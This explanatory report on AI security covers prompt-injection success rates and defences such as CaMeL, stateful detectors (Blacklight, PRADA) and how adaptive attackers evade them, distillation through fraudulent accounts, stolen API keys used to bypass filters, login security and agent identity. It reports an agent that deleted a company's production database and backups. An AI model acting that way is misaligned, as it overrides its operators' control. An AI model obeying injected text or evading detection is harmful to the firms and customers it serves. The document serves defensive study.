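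The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded in 11% of trials. CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tested them on others. In that test, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target firm.

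CAISI also looked at five attack tasks separately, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% when attackers could try each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The average stayed at 80% because the agent was much harder to push into some tasks than others. Running a malicious program often succeeded and is among the most damaging tasks, so a single average can hide the risk that matters most to a buyer.

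CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once. Attack success rates varied sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones too, but the reverse was rare.

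### Injection figures for 2026 models

Developers have since trained their models to resist injections, and some publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. The results depend heavily on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed when the agent was writing code in a restricted environment. When the agent operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, and Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered it only to 57.1%.

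Figures from July 2026 are much better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
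| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Opus 5 also did well as a browser agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. This is encouraging, but the result is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2% even if real attacks resemble those in the test, and the history of the twelve defences suggests that they won't.

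Buyers cannot easily compare developers' defenses against prompt injection, because developers publish different tests. VentureBeat compared what four of them had published for their spring 2026 models. Anthropic had tested injections in four kinds of use, OpenAI had tested them in one, using known attacks, Meta had relied on AgentDojo, and Google had published no injection test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools. A firm that wants an agent to read its mail therefore needs the failure rate for attacks that come through tools.

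### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Other designs limit what injected text can do once it gets past the filters. The best known is CaMeL (2025), and several of its inventors also worked on the study of the twelve defences. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how CaMeL checks an agent's actions, and the retailer's refund agent can serve as an example.

The manager asks the agent to pay the refund that a customer requests in her latest email. The system writes a plan from this request alone, in a restricted form of Python: open the email, find the order number and the amount, look up the order, and refund the amount to the card on file. A program called an interpreter then runs these steps. The email can supply an order number and an amount, but it cannot add a step. If the email also contains an instruction to forward other customers' messages, the agent won't forward them,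 because the plan has no step for that.

A dishonest customer can still write a false amount. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the labels against a policy before every action. The retailer's policy might require an amount taken from a customer's email to match the order, or require a person to approve anything over £50. These checks are more specific than a permission for the whole agent. If an agent has permission to send email, an injection can make it put secrets into a plausible message, but CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from.

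An agent restricted by a fixed plan or a strict policy completes fewer tasks. A fixed plan works for a refund, where the steps are known in advance, but not for a request such as "deal with whatever is in the inbox", because nobody can list the steps before reading the mail. The agent then has to ask a person or leave the task undone. A policy that is too strict also blocks honest requests, as a filter does when it raises a false alarm. A firm with a few routine jobs loses little, but the loss could be severe for a general assistant, since people want one for the jobs they haven't planned.

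*Operationalizing CaMeL* also points to a weakness in the interpreter. Some Python features make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow, so a simpler, purpose-built language would allow stronger guarantees.

People who favour filters point out that a filter needs no change to the model or to the way the agent works, and that it also addresses jailbreaks. CaMeL does little against jailbreaks because it trusts the user's request, and in a jailbreak the request is the attack. Even Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a limited protection against unskilled attackers.

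The most ambitious claim for layered defences is that enough layers bring the risk close to zero. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who says that Opus 5's training, probes for injections and a protective mode in the company's coding tool together reduce successful attacks to "~0". He is describing his own employer's product, and figures near zero had also been reported for the twelve defences. Schneier considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

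Firms can use both approaches. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines a filter called Prompt Shields with spotlighting and has developed FIDES, which, like CaMeL, controls where information may flow.

An imperfect filter helps more against jailbreaks than against injections. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a weapon that takes many steps to make. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, his chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which they would not be if he had a universal jailbreak. Someone who wants the retailer's customer list, however, needs only one injection to work, and he can send as many emails as he likes. For the refund agent, then, a fixed plan is probably a better investment than a better filter.

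## Can attacks spread over many queries be detected?

A fraudster who wants the retailer's image classifier to label his intact kettle "damaged" seldom succeeds with the first altered photo. Without the model's weights, he has to upload one slightly altered photo after another, keeping the changes that bring him closer to that label. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran five attacks of this kind on four image classifiers in *Blacklight*. Most needed between several hundred and tens of thousands of queries to produce one adversarial example.

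Each of these uploads looks like an ordinary photo of a kettle, but an honest customer would not send a thousand versions of the same photo. Model extraction is also hard to detect from a single query, because a rival who gets one prediction from the fraud classifier is using the service as intended.

A detector that looks for such sequences has to remember earlier queries, so researchers call it stateful.

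### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed what they believed was the first detector to use a history of queries against adversarial examples. It has four steps:

1. A small neural network, called a similarity encoder, turns each uploaded image into a list of 256 numbers, which serves as a fingerprint. Chen and colleagues trained it to give an image and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy nearly the same numbers.
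2. The service stores the fingerprints of each account's recent queries.
3. When a new query x arrives, the service finds the 50 stored fingerprints closest to it and averages their distances.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the service treats the query as part of an attack. It can then close the account and clear its history.

With E(x) for the fingerprint and x₁ to x₅₀ for the closest earlier queries, the score is

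d(x) = (1/50) × Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖₂

A low score means the account has recently sent many near-duplicates. The threshold is set so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the classifier's training images if someone sent them all in random order.

An attacker who loses an account can open another, so Chen and colleagues counted how many accounts an attacker would lose for each adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, one standard attack lost 288 accounts and another lost 6,377. They then tested attackers who know about the detector and disguise each query, for instance by changing its brightness. With the best disguise, produced by a neural network trained for the purpose, the attack succeeded 76% of the time and lost 97 accounts.

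Some attacks leave no such history. A fraudster who develops the attack on his own model, and relies on it to transfer to the target, uploads only the finished photo. Someone who is content with any misclassified image doesn't need to search at all, because a classifier that is right 92% of the time gets about one ordinary image in 13 wrong.

### Blacklight

Li and colleagues doubted that closing accounts would stop a determined attacker, because opening new ones is usually easy. Their system, Blacklight, keeps one store for all accounts and rejects suspicious queries instead of closing accounts. It makes its fingerprints from hashes:

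1. It rounds every pixel value coarsely, in steps of 50, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It writes the values in one long row and computes a hash of every run of 20 neighbouring values. A small CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 hashes. The service adds a secret random value before hashing, so an outsider can't predict the results.
3. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
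4. It rejects the query if more than 25 of the 50 hashes match those of any earlier query.

If an attacker changes one pixel value enough to survive the rounding, only the 20 runs that contain it get new hashes. Most likely none of those 20 is among the 50 that Blacklight kept, so the old and new fingerprints match completely.

In the tests, Blacklight detected four of the five attacks within seven queries and the fifth within 48. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, and the false-positive rate was below 0.1%. Li and colleagues also tested the detector from 2019 on CIFAR-10. It detected every attack but flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries, partly because it clears its history after each alarm. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases.

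Blacklight has to empty its store periodically, for example once a day. A patient attacker could stop after each rejection and continue after the next reset, but the fastest attack would then take about three years.

### Attackers who learn from rejections

Blacklight held up when Li and colleagues tested it against attackers who knew about it, but a better attack followed, as with the detectors for single images. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker learns from every rejection that his query was too similar to an earlier one. He can gradually work out how different his queries have to be and adjust the search to stay just outside the limit.

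They adapted six known attacks in this way and tested them on four stateful defences, including Blacklight and the 2019 detector. All six had failed completely against Blacklight before the changes. Afterwards, their success rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the best attack on each of three image collections reached at least 99%.

Blacklight hardly made the attacks more expensive. One attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 900 queries against an unprotected classifier and about 1,500 against one with Blacklight. Commercial services charged $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so the difference was less than a dollar. In the most expensive case, it was about $18.

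Closing accounts worked no better. Newer attacks need fewer queries, so an attacker used up only two or three accounts to make the 2019 system give any wrong label, and about 20 to make it give a chosen one.

Feng and colleagues also tried to repair the defences. When they made Blacklight stricter, its false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Two other kinds of image fingerprint did not help, and one attack still succeeded 95% of the time against Blacklight combined with a second defence. A service could hide its rejections by returning random labels, but an attacker might recognise the randomness from the pattern of answers, and an honest customer who sent the same photo twice could get two different labels.

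*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the trade-off between detecting attacks and not flagging honest users, and derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of fingerprints. Better fingerprints may therefore improve the trade-off, but they probably can't eliminate it.

Blacklight would still stop someone who runs a standard attack unchanged, but it is a weak defence against anyone who has read the 2023 paper.

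### PRADA and model extraction

An attacker who wants to copy a classifier needs varied queries that reveal as much as possible about how the model decides, not thousands of versions of one photo. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks at the overall pattern of distances between a client's queries.

Distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected distances between legitimate users' queries to do the same. Many extraction attacks start with a few real images and generate the rest by altering them in steps of a fixed size, so the distances between their queries cluster around a few values.

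PRADA measures the distance from each new query to the nearest stored query from the same client that received the same label. It starts testing once it has more than 100 distances. It leaves out extreme values and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a standard measure of how closely a set of numbers fits a normal distribution:

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² ÷ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in order of size, x̄ is their average, and aᵢ are fixed constants derived from the normal distribution. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ.

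On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and a third, much slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a classifier of road signs, PRADA raised no false alarms at δ = 0.87 but missed an attack that altered its images in large steps. At δ = 0.94, it detected that attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms in a test that imitated a car approaching a sign, where the camera sends a series of similar pictures.

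An attacker can hide the pattern by adding useless queries that fill in the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes at least three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack uses. Splitting the queries among several accounts is easier, because PRADA examines each client separately and, with enough accounts, none sends enough queries to reveal the pattern.

Other attackers send real images instead of generating artificial ones. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA does not detect KnockoffNets, an extraction method that uses ordinary pictures from an unrelated collection. In one test, the attacker queried a digit classifier with pictures of clothes. The distances between real pictures look natural, even though none of them shows a digit.

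### Distillation through false accounts

Attackers usually extract language models by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission. The company counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

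| Laboratory | Exchanges claimed | What the prompts sought | Signals that Anthropic names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata traced to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
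| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched public product plans |

On average, this is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. A test like PRADA's, which examines each client separately, would have little evidence of an attack. Anthropic instead looked for links between accounts. Besides the signals in the table, it compared IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet, and received information from other companies that had seen the same actors.

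The individual prompts looked harmless. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations of such a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The laboratories reached Claude through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic says it noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

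In response, Anthropic built classifiers for distillation traffic and tools to find coordinated accounts. It shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the categories that the false accounts had most often exploited. The company is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers, but has published no results.

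Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic released no logs and no detection or false-positive rates, and its count covers only the campaigns it found. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported the figures the same day Anthropic made its claims. Anthropic also competes with the three laboratories and used the announcement to argue for the export controls on advanced chips that it has long supported. The account could still be true, and shared payment methods and matching staff profiles would be strong evidence for it if an independent party could examine them.

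According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, three leading US developers reported large-scale extraction that month. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Just Security concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. The number of exchanges only weakly supports that conclusion, because it doesn't measure how much a rival's model improved. DeepSeek, whose efficiency attracted the most attention, accounts for about 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's count.

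### Storage, privacy and honest customers

Fingerprints cost little to store. Chen and colleagues considered an account that queried Google's image service nonstop at its limit of 1,800 queries a minute. In 100 hours it would produce 10.8 million fingerprints, which take up 5.5 gigabytes and would have cost about $0.14 a month to store in 2019. Blacklight needs about 2 gigabytes for a million queries.

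Privacy is a bigger concern, and it depends on what the service keeps. PRADA stores some of the images, and a photo of a broken kettle may show a customer's kitchen. Blacklight keeps only hashes, which are hard to turn back into images. Linking accounts also requires payment details, IP addresses and times of use, which are sensitive even if the provider deletes every prompt.

A longer history gives better protection but puts more data at risk. If an attacker has to wait for the history to expire 97 times, a 100-hour history delays him by more than a year, and a 24-hour history by about three months.

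False alarms fall mostly on customers who send many similar requests. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a business that submits 1,000 photos a day can expect one false alarm a day, which is intolerable if each alarm closes its account. Rejecting a single query does much less harm. The published rates come from image datasets, not from customers' real queries. Blacklight would reject a photo that a customer uploaded again because the page froze, since it would match her earlier query exactly.

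The retailer's email agent might also look suspicious to the company that supplies its language model, because it sends the same long instruction with every customer email, thousands of times a day, for one narrow task. A provider that looked only for repetition would mistake this traffic for distillation. Links to hundreds of other accounts are a better sign of distillation, though an honest reseller's customers may have such links too.

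A rate limit, which caps the number of requests an account may send in a given time, needs no fingerprints, but it has to suit the service. Google's limit of 1,800 queries a minute would allow the attack that needed about 1,500 queries to finish within a minute. The retailer can be much stricter, since few people claim for more than one broken kettle. If it accepts five photos a day from each account, the same attack takes 300 days from one account, but only a day from 300 accounts. The retailer therefore also has to make accounts harder to obtain, for example by asking for a valid order number with each claim or by checking customers' identities.

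## How do people prove who they are to an AI system?

Identity proofing connects a real person to an account once, and authentication then has to show at every login that the same person has come back. Checking a customer's identity before she opens an account achieves little if someone else can log in to the retailer's system as her a week later.

The damage an impostor can do depends on whose account they enter. With a customer's account, they can send queries at the customer's expense, but with an engineer's account they may be able to copy the model's weights, take over the computers the firm uses to train its models, or switch off the live model's filters.

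### Passwords, codes and push approvals

A fraudster can steal an engineer's password by phishing. He sends her a link to a page that looks like the repository's login page and has nearly the same address, and she types her password into it.

Many services therefore use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. A one-time code from the phone stops a thief who has only the password. It doesn't stop a fraudster who uses a copied login page to relay details in real time, because the engineer types both the password and the code into the copy, and the fraudster passes them to the real site within seconds.

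With push approval, an app on the user's phone asks her to confirm that she is trying to log in. If she is on a fake copy of the login page, she expects the request and approves it. A fraudster who already has her password can also send repeated requests until she gives in. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes this tactic as MFA fatigue.

Yubico, which sells hardware keys and so has an interest in the claim, says that attackers easily intercept or bypass text-message codes and push notifications. The weakness is real, because both methods rely on the engineer to notice that a login page is fake.

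### How a passkey login works

A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys. When the engineer registers, her device creates a pair for the repository's web address, keeps the private key and sends the repository the public one. The public key can only check signatures made with the private key, so a thief who copies the repository's list of public keys can't use it to log in.

A login then has five steps:

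1. The repository sends a challenge, a long random value that it uses only once.
2. The engineer's browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to and passes the request to her device.
3. The device looks for a private key that belongs to that site. She confirms the login with a touch, and usually a PIN or fingerprint.
4. The device signs the challenge together with the site's address and returns the signature.
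5. The repository checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

If an engineer opens a copy of the login page, the browser gives the device the false page's address. The device has no key for that address, so the login fails even if the engineer suspects nothing. If the device did sign, the repository would reject the signature because it would contain the wrong address. An attacker can't reuse an old signature either, because each login has a new challenge.

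Some passkeys have a private key that never leaves a hardware key, a small device that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone. Others synchronise between a person's devices through an online account. These also resist phishing, but a thief who takes over the account may obtain a copy of the private key.

A passkey protects only the login. Afterwards the site usually gives the browser a session token so the engineer doesn't have to log in again for every click. This is often a bearer token, and malicious software on her laptop can copy it.

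Attackers can also get in through account recovery. If the help desk replaces lost keys after a phone call, a fraudster can call and pose as the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes an optional setting that disables passwords, disables recovery by email or text message, and shortens sessions. With this setting on, OpenAI's support staff can't restore the account, so according to OpenAI, a user who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. An employer can reduce this risk by giving each engineer a second key and storing it safely.

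### NIST's three levels

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) set rules for logging in to US government services. They use three authentication assurance levels (AALs) to define how strong a login has to be, and other organisations can use the same levels. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* lists the requirements for each level.

| Level | What the user must present | Resistance to phishing | Longest time before a new login |
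|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor, such as a password | Optional | 30 days (recommended) |
| AAL2 | Two different factors | The service must offer at least one resistant method | 24 hours, or 1 hour without activity (both recommended) |
| AAL3 | A private key that cannot leave its hardware, plus a password, PIN or biometric check | Required | 12 hours (required), or 15 minutes without activity (recommended) |

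A password with a one-time code satisfies AAL2, so a firm can meet that level and still lose an account to a fake login page. To prevent this, NIST requires federal agencies' staff and contractors to use phishing-resistant logins. Synchronised passkeys don't qualify for AAL3 because they copy the private key between devices, and AAL3 requires a key that can't be exported.

After an hour of inactivity, an engineer at AAL2 may continue with just her password or fingerprint, provided the overall time limit hasn't expired, while at AAL3 she has to repeat the full login. Logging in again is annoying for someone watching a long training run, but she could watch it through an account that can only read the progress charts.

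For the retailer, AAL3 seems right for anyone who can access the weights or change the live model. AAL2 with a phishing-resistant method is probably enough for other staff.

### Access for a few hours

Even a strong login doesn't help if an attacker takes over the session afterwards, so staff shouldn't have dangerous permissions all the time. With just-in-time access, an engineer's account normally can't read a model's weights. When she needs them, she submits a request stating which model, why and for how long, and a colleague approves it. The system then grants the permission, records it and withdraws it when the time is up.

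With just-in-time access, an engineer who needs the model weights for four hours a month has an account that can read them only about 0.5% of the time. A thief who takes over the engineer's session at any other time has to request access, and a colleague will see the request. NIST notes that just-in-time access is still far from universal, even though more organisations are adopting zero trust.

The second person also protects against a dishonest or careless employee, which is why RAND's third security level forbids staff to approve their own access to weights. In the retailer's machine learning team, the rules might look like this:

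| Role | Sensitive action | How long access lasts | Second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Downloading weights | A few hours, for one model | Yes |
| Cluster administrator | Taking full control of the training machines | Until the repair is finished | Yes, or a review the next day in an emergency |
| Deployment engineer | Replacing the live model or changing its filters | One release | Yes |
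| Data engineer | Adding training data from outside | One dataset | Yes |
| Identity administrator | Creating accounts, replacing lost keys | One task | Yes |
| Labeller | Marking examples as honest or fraudulent | While employed | No |

Identity administrators are easy to overlook because their job involves no models, but they could register a new hardware key under a researcher's name and then log in as that researcher. Cluster administrators pose a similar risk because they can often read the files of every training job, regardless of the repository's permissions.

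Approvals lose their value if people stop reading the requests. Fisher and Galluzzo say this of AI agents that keep asking their users for permission, and it surely applies to a colleague who receives thirty requests a day. The retailer should require a second approval only for the few actions that could do serious harm. Two employees who conspire can still approve each other's requests, although the log will record those approvals.

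### API keys

Customers usually call a model from a program through an application programming interface (API), the part of a service that other programs use. The program may run when nobody is there to touch a hardware key, so the provider issues an API key, which works like a bearer token and which the program sends with every request. The provider looks up the key's account, applies that account's permissions and bills it.

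A passkey's private key stays on the device, whereas anyone who copies an API key can send the same requests as its owner. NIST points out that API keys don't prove identity, usually give broad access to a service and are often stored unprotected in settings files and logs. Someone using a stolen key is also harder to notice than someone who opens a false account, because the owner's account already has a good record.

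In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a US federal court in Virginia, accusing them of stealing API keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, including several American companies. The case became public in January 2025. According to the complaint, the group built software that used the keys to generate images and bypass the service's filters, and sold access to others. Microsoft noticed the misuse in July 2024 but couldn't say exactly how the group had obtained all the keys.

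Microsoft cancelled the access it had traced to the group, and the court let it seize a website the operation depended on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the accused, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said users of the service had made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The login check worked as designed throughout, accepting the keys because they were genuine.

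Customers can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each program its own key with a spending cap and replacing the keys often. If a key lasts seven days and a thief copies it at a random moment, he has on average three and a half days to use it. Replacement doesn't help if he can still read the file where the customer stores the new key. A provider can also accept a key only from listed internet addresses, as OpenAI does for its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber.

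### Identity checks for cyber capabilities

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic introduced identity checks for customers who wanted more help with security work, because filters often can't distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones by wording alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing her own software or an attacker who has copied someone else's. Both companies therefore block much of this work for ordinary users and relax the blocks for verified users.

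OpenAI started its programme in February and now calls it Daybreak. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers on 6 October.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a vulnerability is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them |
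| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on stronger models, and access to specialised cyber models |

Individuals applying to Anthropic need a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. A company called Persona carries out the check. OpenAI also uses Persona, and it considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations must prove they are registered businesses.

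For the higher tiers, the applicant's work matters too, though much of the information about it and the applicant's security is self-reported. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks an in-house red team (staff who attack their own employer's systems to test them) for evidence of the firm's security programme, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and proof of skill such as professional certificates. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. Organisations must also declare that they use certain controls, which for the two higher tiers include background checks and phishing-resistant logins.

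OpenAI and Anthropic both try to ensure that only the person they verified can use a verified account. OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key, and existing members must have one by 1 October 2026. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager isn't enough. When members register a key, OpenAI checks signed information about its model. Anthropic extends its requirement for phishing-resistant logins to Defense Access from 15 December and stops accepting API keys there, so programs have to use short-lived credentials issued to the software itself.

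Anthropic tested the effect of its tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with a set of ten simulated cyber operations, each attempted five times. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results:

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
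| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Every row used the same model, so a stolen Red Team account would be far more useful to a criminal than an ordinary one. The test doesn't measure how many dishonest applicants pass the identity check, or how often the safeguards interrupt honest defensive work. A passport identifies someone but is little evidence of their intentions. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks won't prevent all misuse and presents them as an addition to other safeguards.

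One of those safeguards is monitoring. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations. This is a drawback for defenders, because their conversations may describe unfixed flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

### Privacy and exclusion

Some users object to handing over their identity documents. People also can't change their faces as easily as they can change a stolen password. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect templates of a user's facial geometry, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models on identity data and that its partners may use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. Its partner Persona holds the identity documents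 and selfies, and Anthropic's staff can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* found no stated limit on how long Persona keeps this data. When OpenAI introduced identity checks for some models in its API, one developer wrote in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement* that he was tired of giving out his ID and later finding that it had leaked.

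The rules also exclude people with legitimate work to do. Neither company accepts applications from individuals for its higher tiers, however good their record, because a firm can supervise its testers and control their laptops in ways a lone researcher can't easily match. Anthropic does accept small testing firms that have existed for a year, employ two certified testers and can document recent work. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Anthropic doesn't accept digital identity cards.

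Verification mistakes are hard to correct. OpenAI admits that it removed some individual members because of a technical problem in its verification process, and it told them to reapply. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user who had had approved access for more than a month reports that he reapplied and was declared ineligible. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another user reports that his work address didn't qualify for the required security setting, and that the personal account support staff advised him to use instead failed the eligibility check.

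These two users' accounts don't show how common such failures are. But in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" so that it would not decide arbitrarily who gets access. Its support staff can neither overturn a rejection nor explain the checks behind it, so a rejected applicant can't tell whether the company kept that promise.

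## How does an automated agent prove which agent it is?

The retailer's refund agent has no person to log in for it, but it still has to prove to the order database that it is the refund agent, not the newsletter program or an intruder's script.

### Borrowed passwords and permanent keys

NIST's August 2026 post on agent identity warns against three quick ways to give an agent access. The manager could type her own password into the agent's settings, run the agent on her laptop under her own account, or create a long-lived API key and paste it into a file.

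First, the retailer loses accountability. Suppose the order database's log attributes 400 refunds on Sunday night to the manager. The log entries would look the same whether she paid the refunds herself, her agent paid them, or a stranger tricked the agent into paying them. This matters most in fields such as finance and health care, which depend on non-repudiation, meaning that a person who authorised a transaction must not be able to deny it convincingly later.

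The agent also inherits all of the manager's permissions, which probably include access to staff records and the power to delete products. Agents make unneeded permissions more dangerous because they may try several routes to a goal, including some nobody expected. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at the software company PocketOS that ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the company's production database and its backups. PocketOS's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone.

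Finally, borrowed access is hard to withdraw. If the refund agent misbehaves, the retailer can change the manager's password, but that also interrupts her work. Credentials can also remain valid after the agent that used them is gone. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, counts such orphaned identities among the main risks of agents.

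Some agents can ask the user for the password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting language models to tools, has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent request information in the middle of a task. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a careless or dishonest developer can ignore it.

NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, gives the same advice in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). He would not let an agent use a person's login, even if the agent works only for that person.

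### SPIFFE and SPIRE

To collect its own credential safely, a program has to prove what it is, and that seems to require another credential. Storing a first password in the program's files doesn't solve this problem, because that password is another permanent secret.

Workload identity gets round the problem because the platform vouches for the program. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an open standard for naming programs and issuing cryptographic identities to them, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, list the two as one possible way to identify agents. The refund agent's identifier might look like this:

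`spiffe://retailer.example/customer-service/refund-agent`

The part after the double slash, retailer.example, is the trust domain, which covers the systems under one administrator's authority. The retailer chooses the rest. The identifier isn't secret, since knowing it doesn't help anyone prove that it is theirs. The proof works as follows:

1. An administrator registers the identifier with a SPIRE server and lists the properties a program must have to receive it. These could be the system account it runs under and a hash of its packaged code.
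2. A small SPIRE helper program on each machine sends the server evidence of which machine it is on, such as a document signed by the cloud provider. The server checks the evidence.
3. The refund agent starts and asks the helper for its identity. It presents no password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is making the request and compares that process with the registered properties.
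5. If they match, the server signs a short-lived certificate that links the identifier to a public key. The agent receives the certificate and the matching private key.
6. When the agent connects to the order database, each side presents its certificate, proves that it holds the private key and checks that the trust domain's authority signed the other's certificate. The database then looks up what the refund agent may do.
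7. The helper obtains a new certificate before the old one expires.

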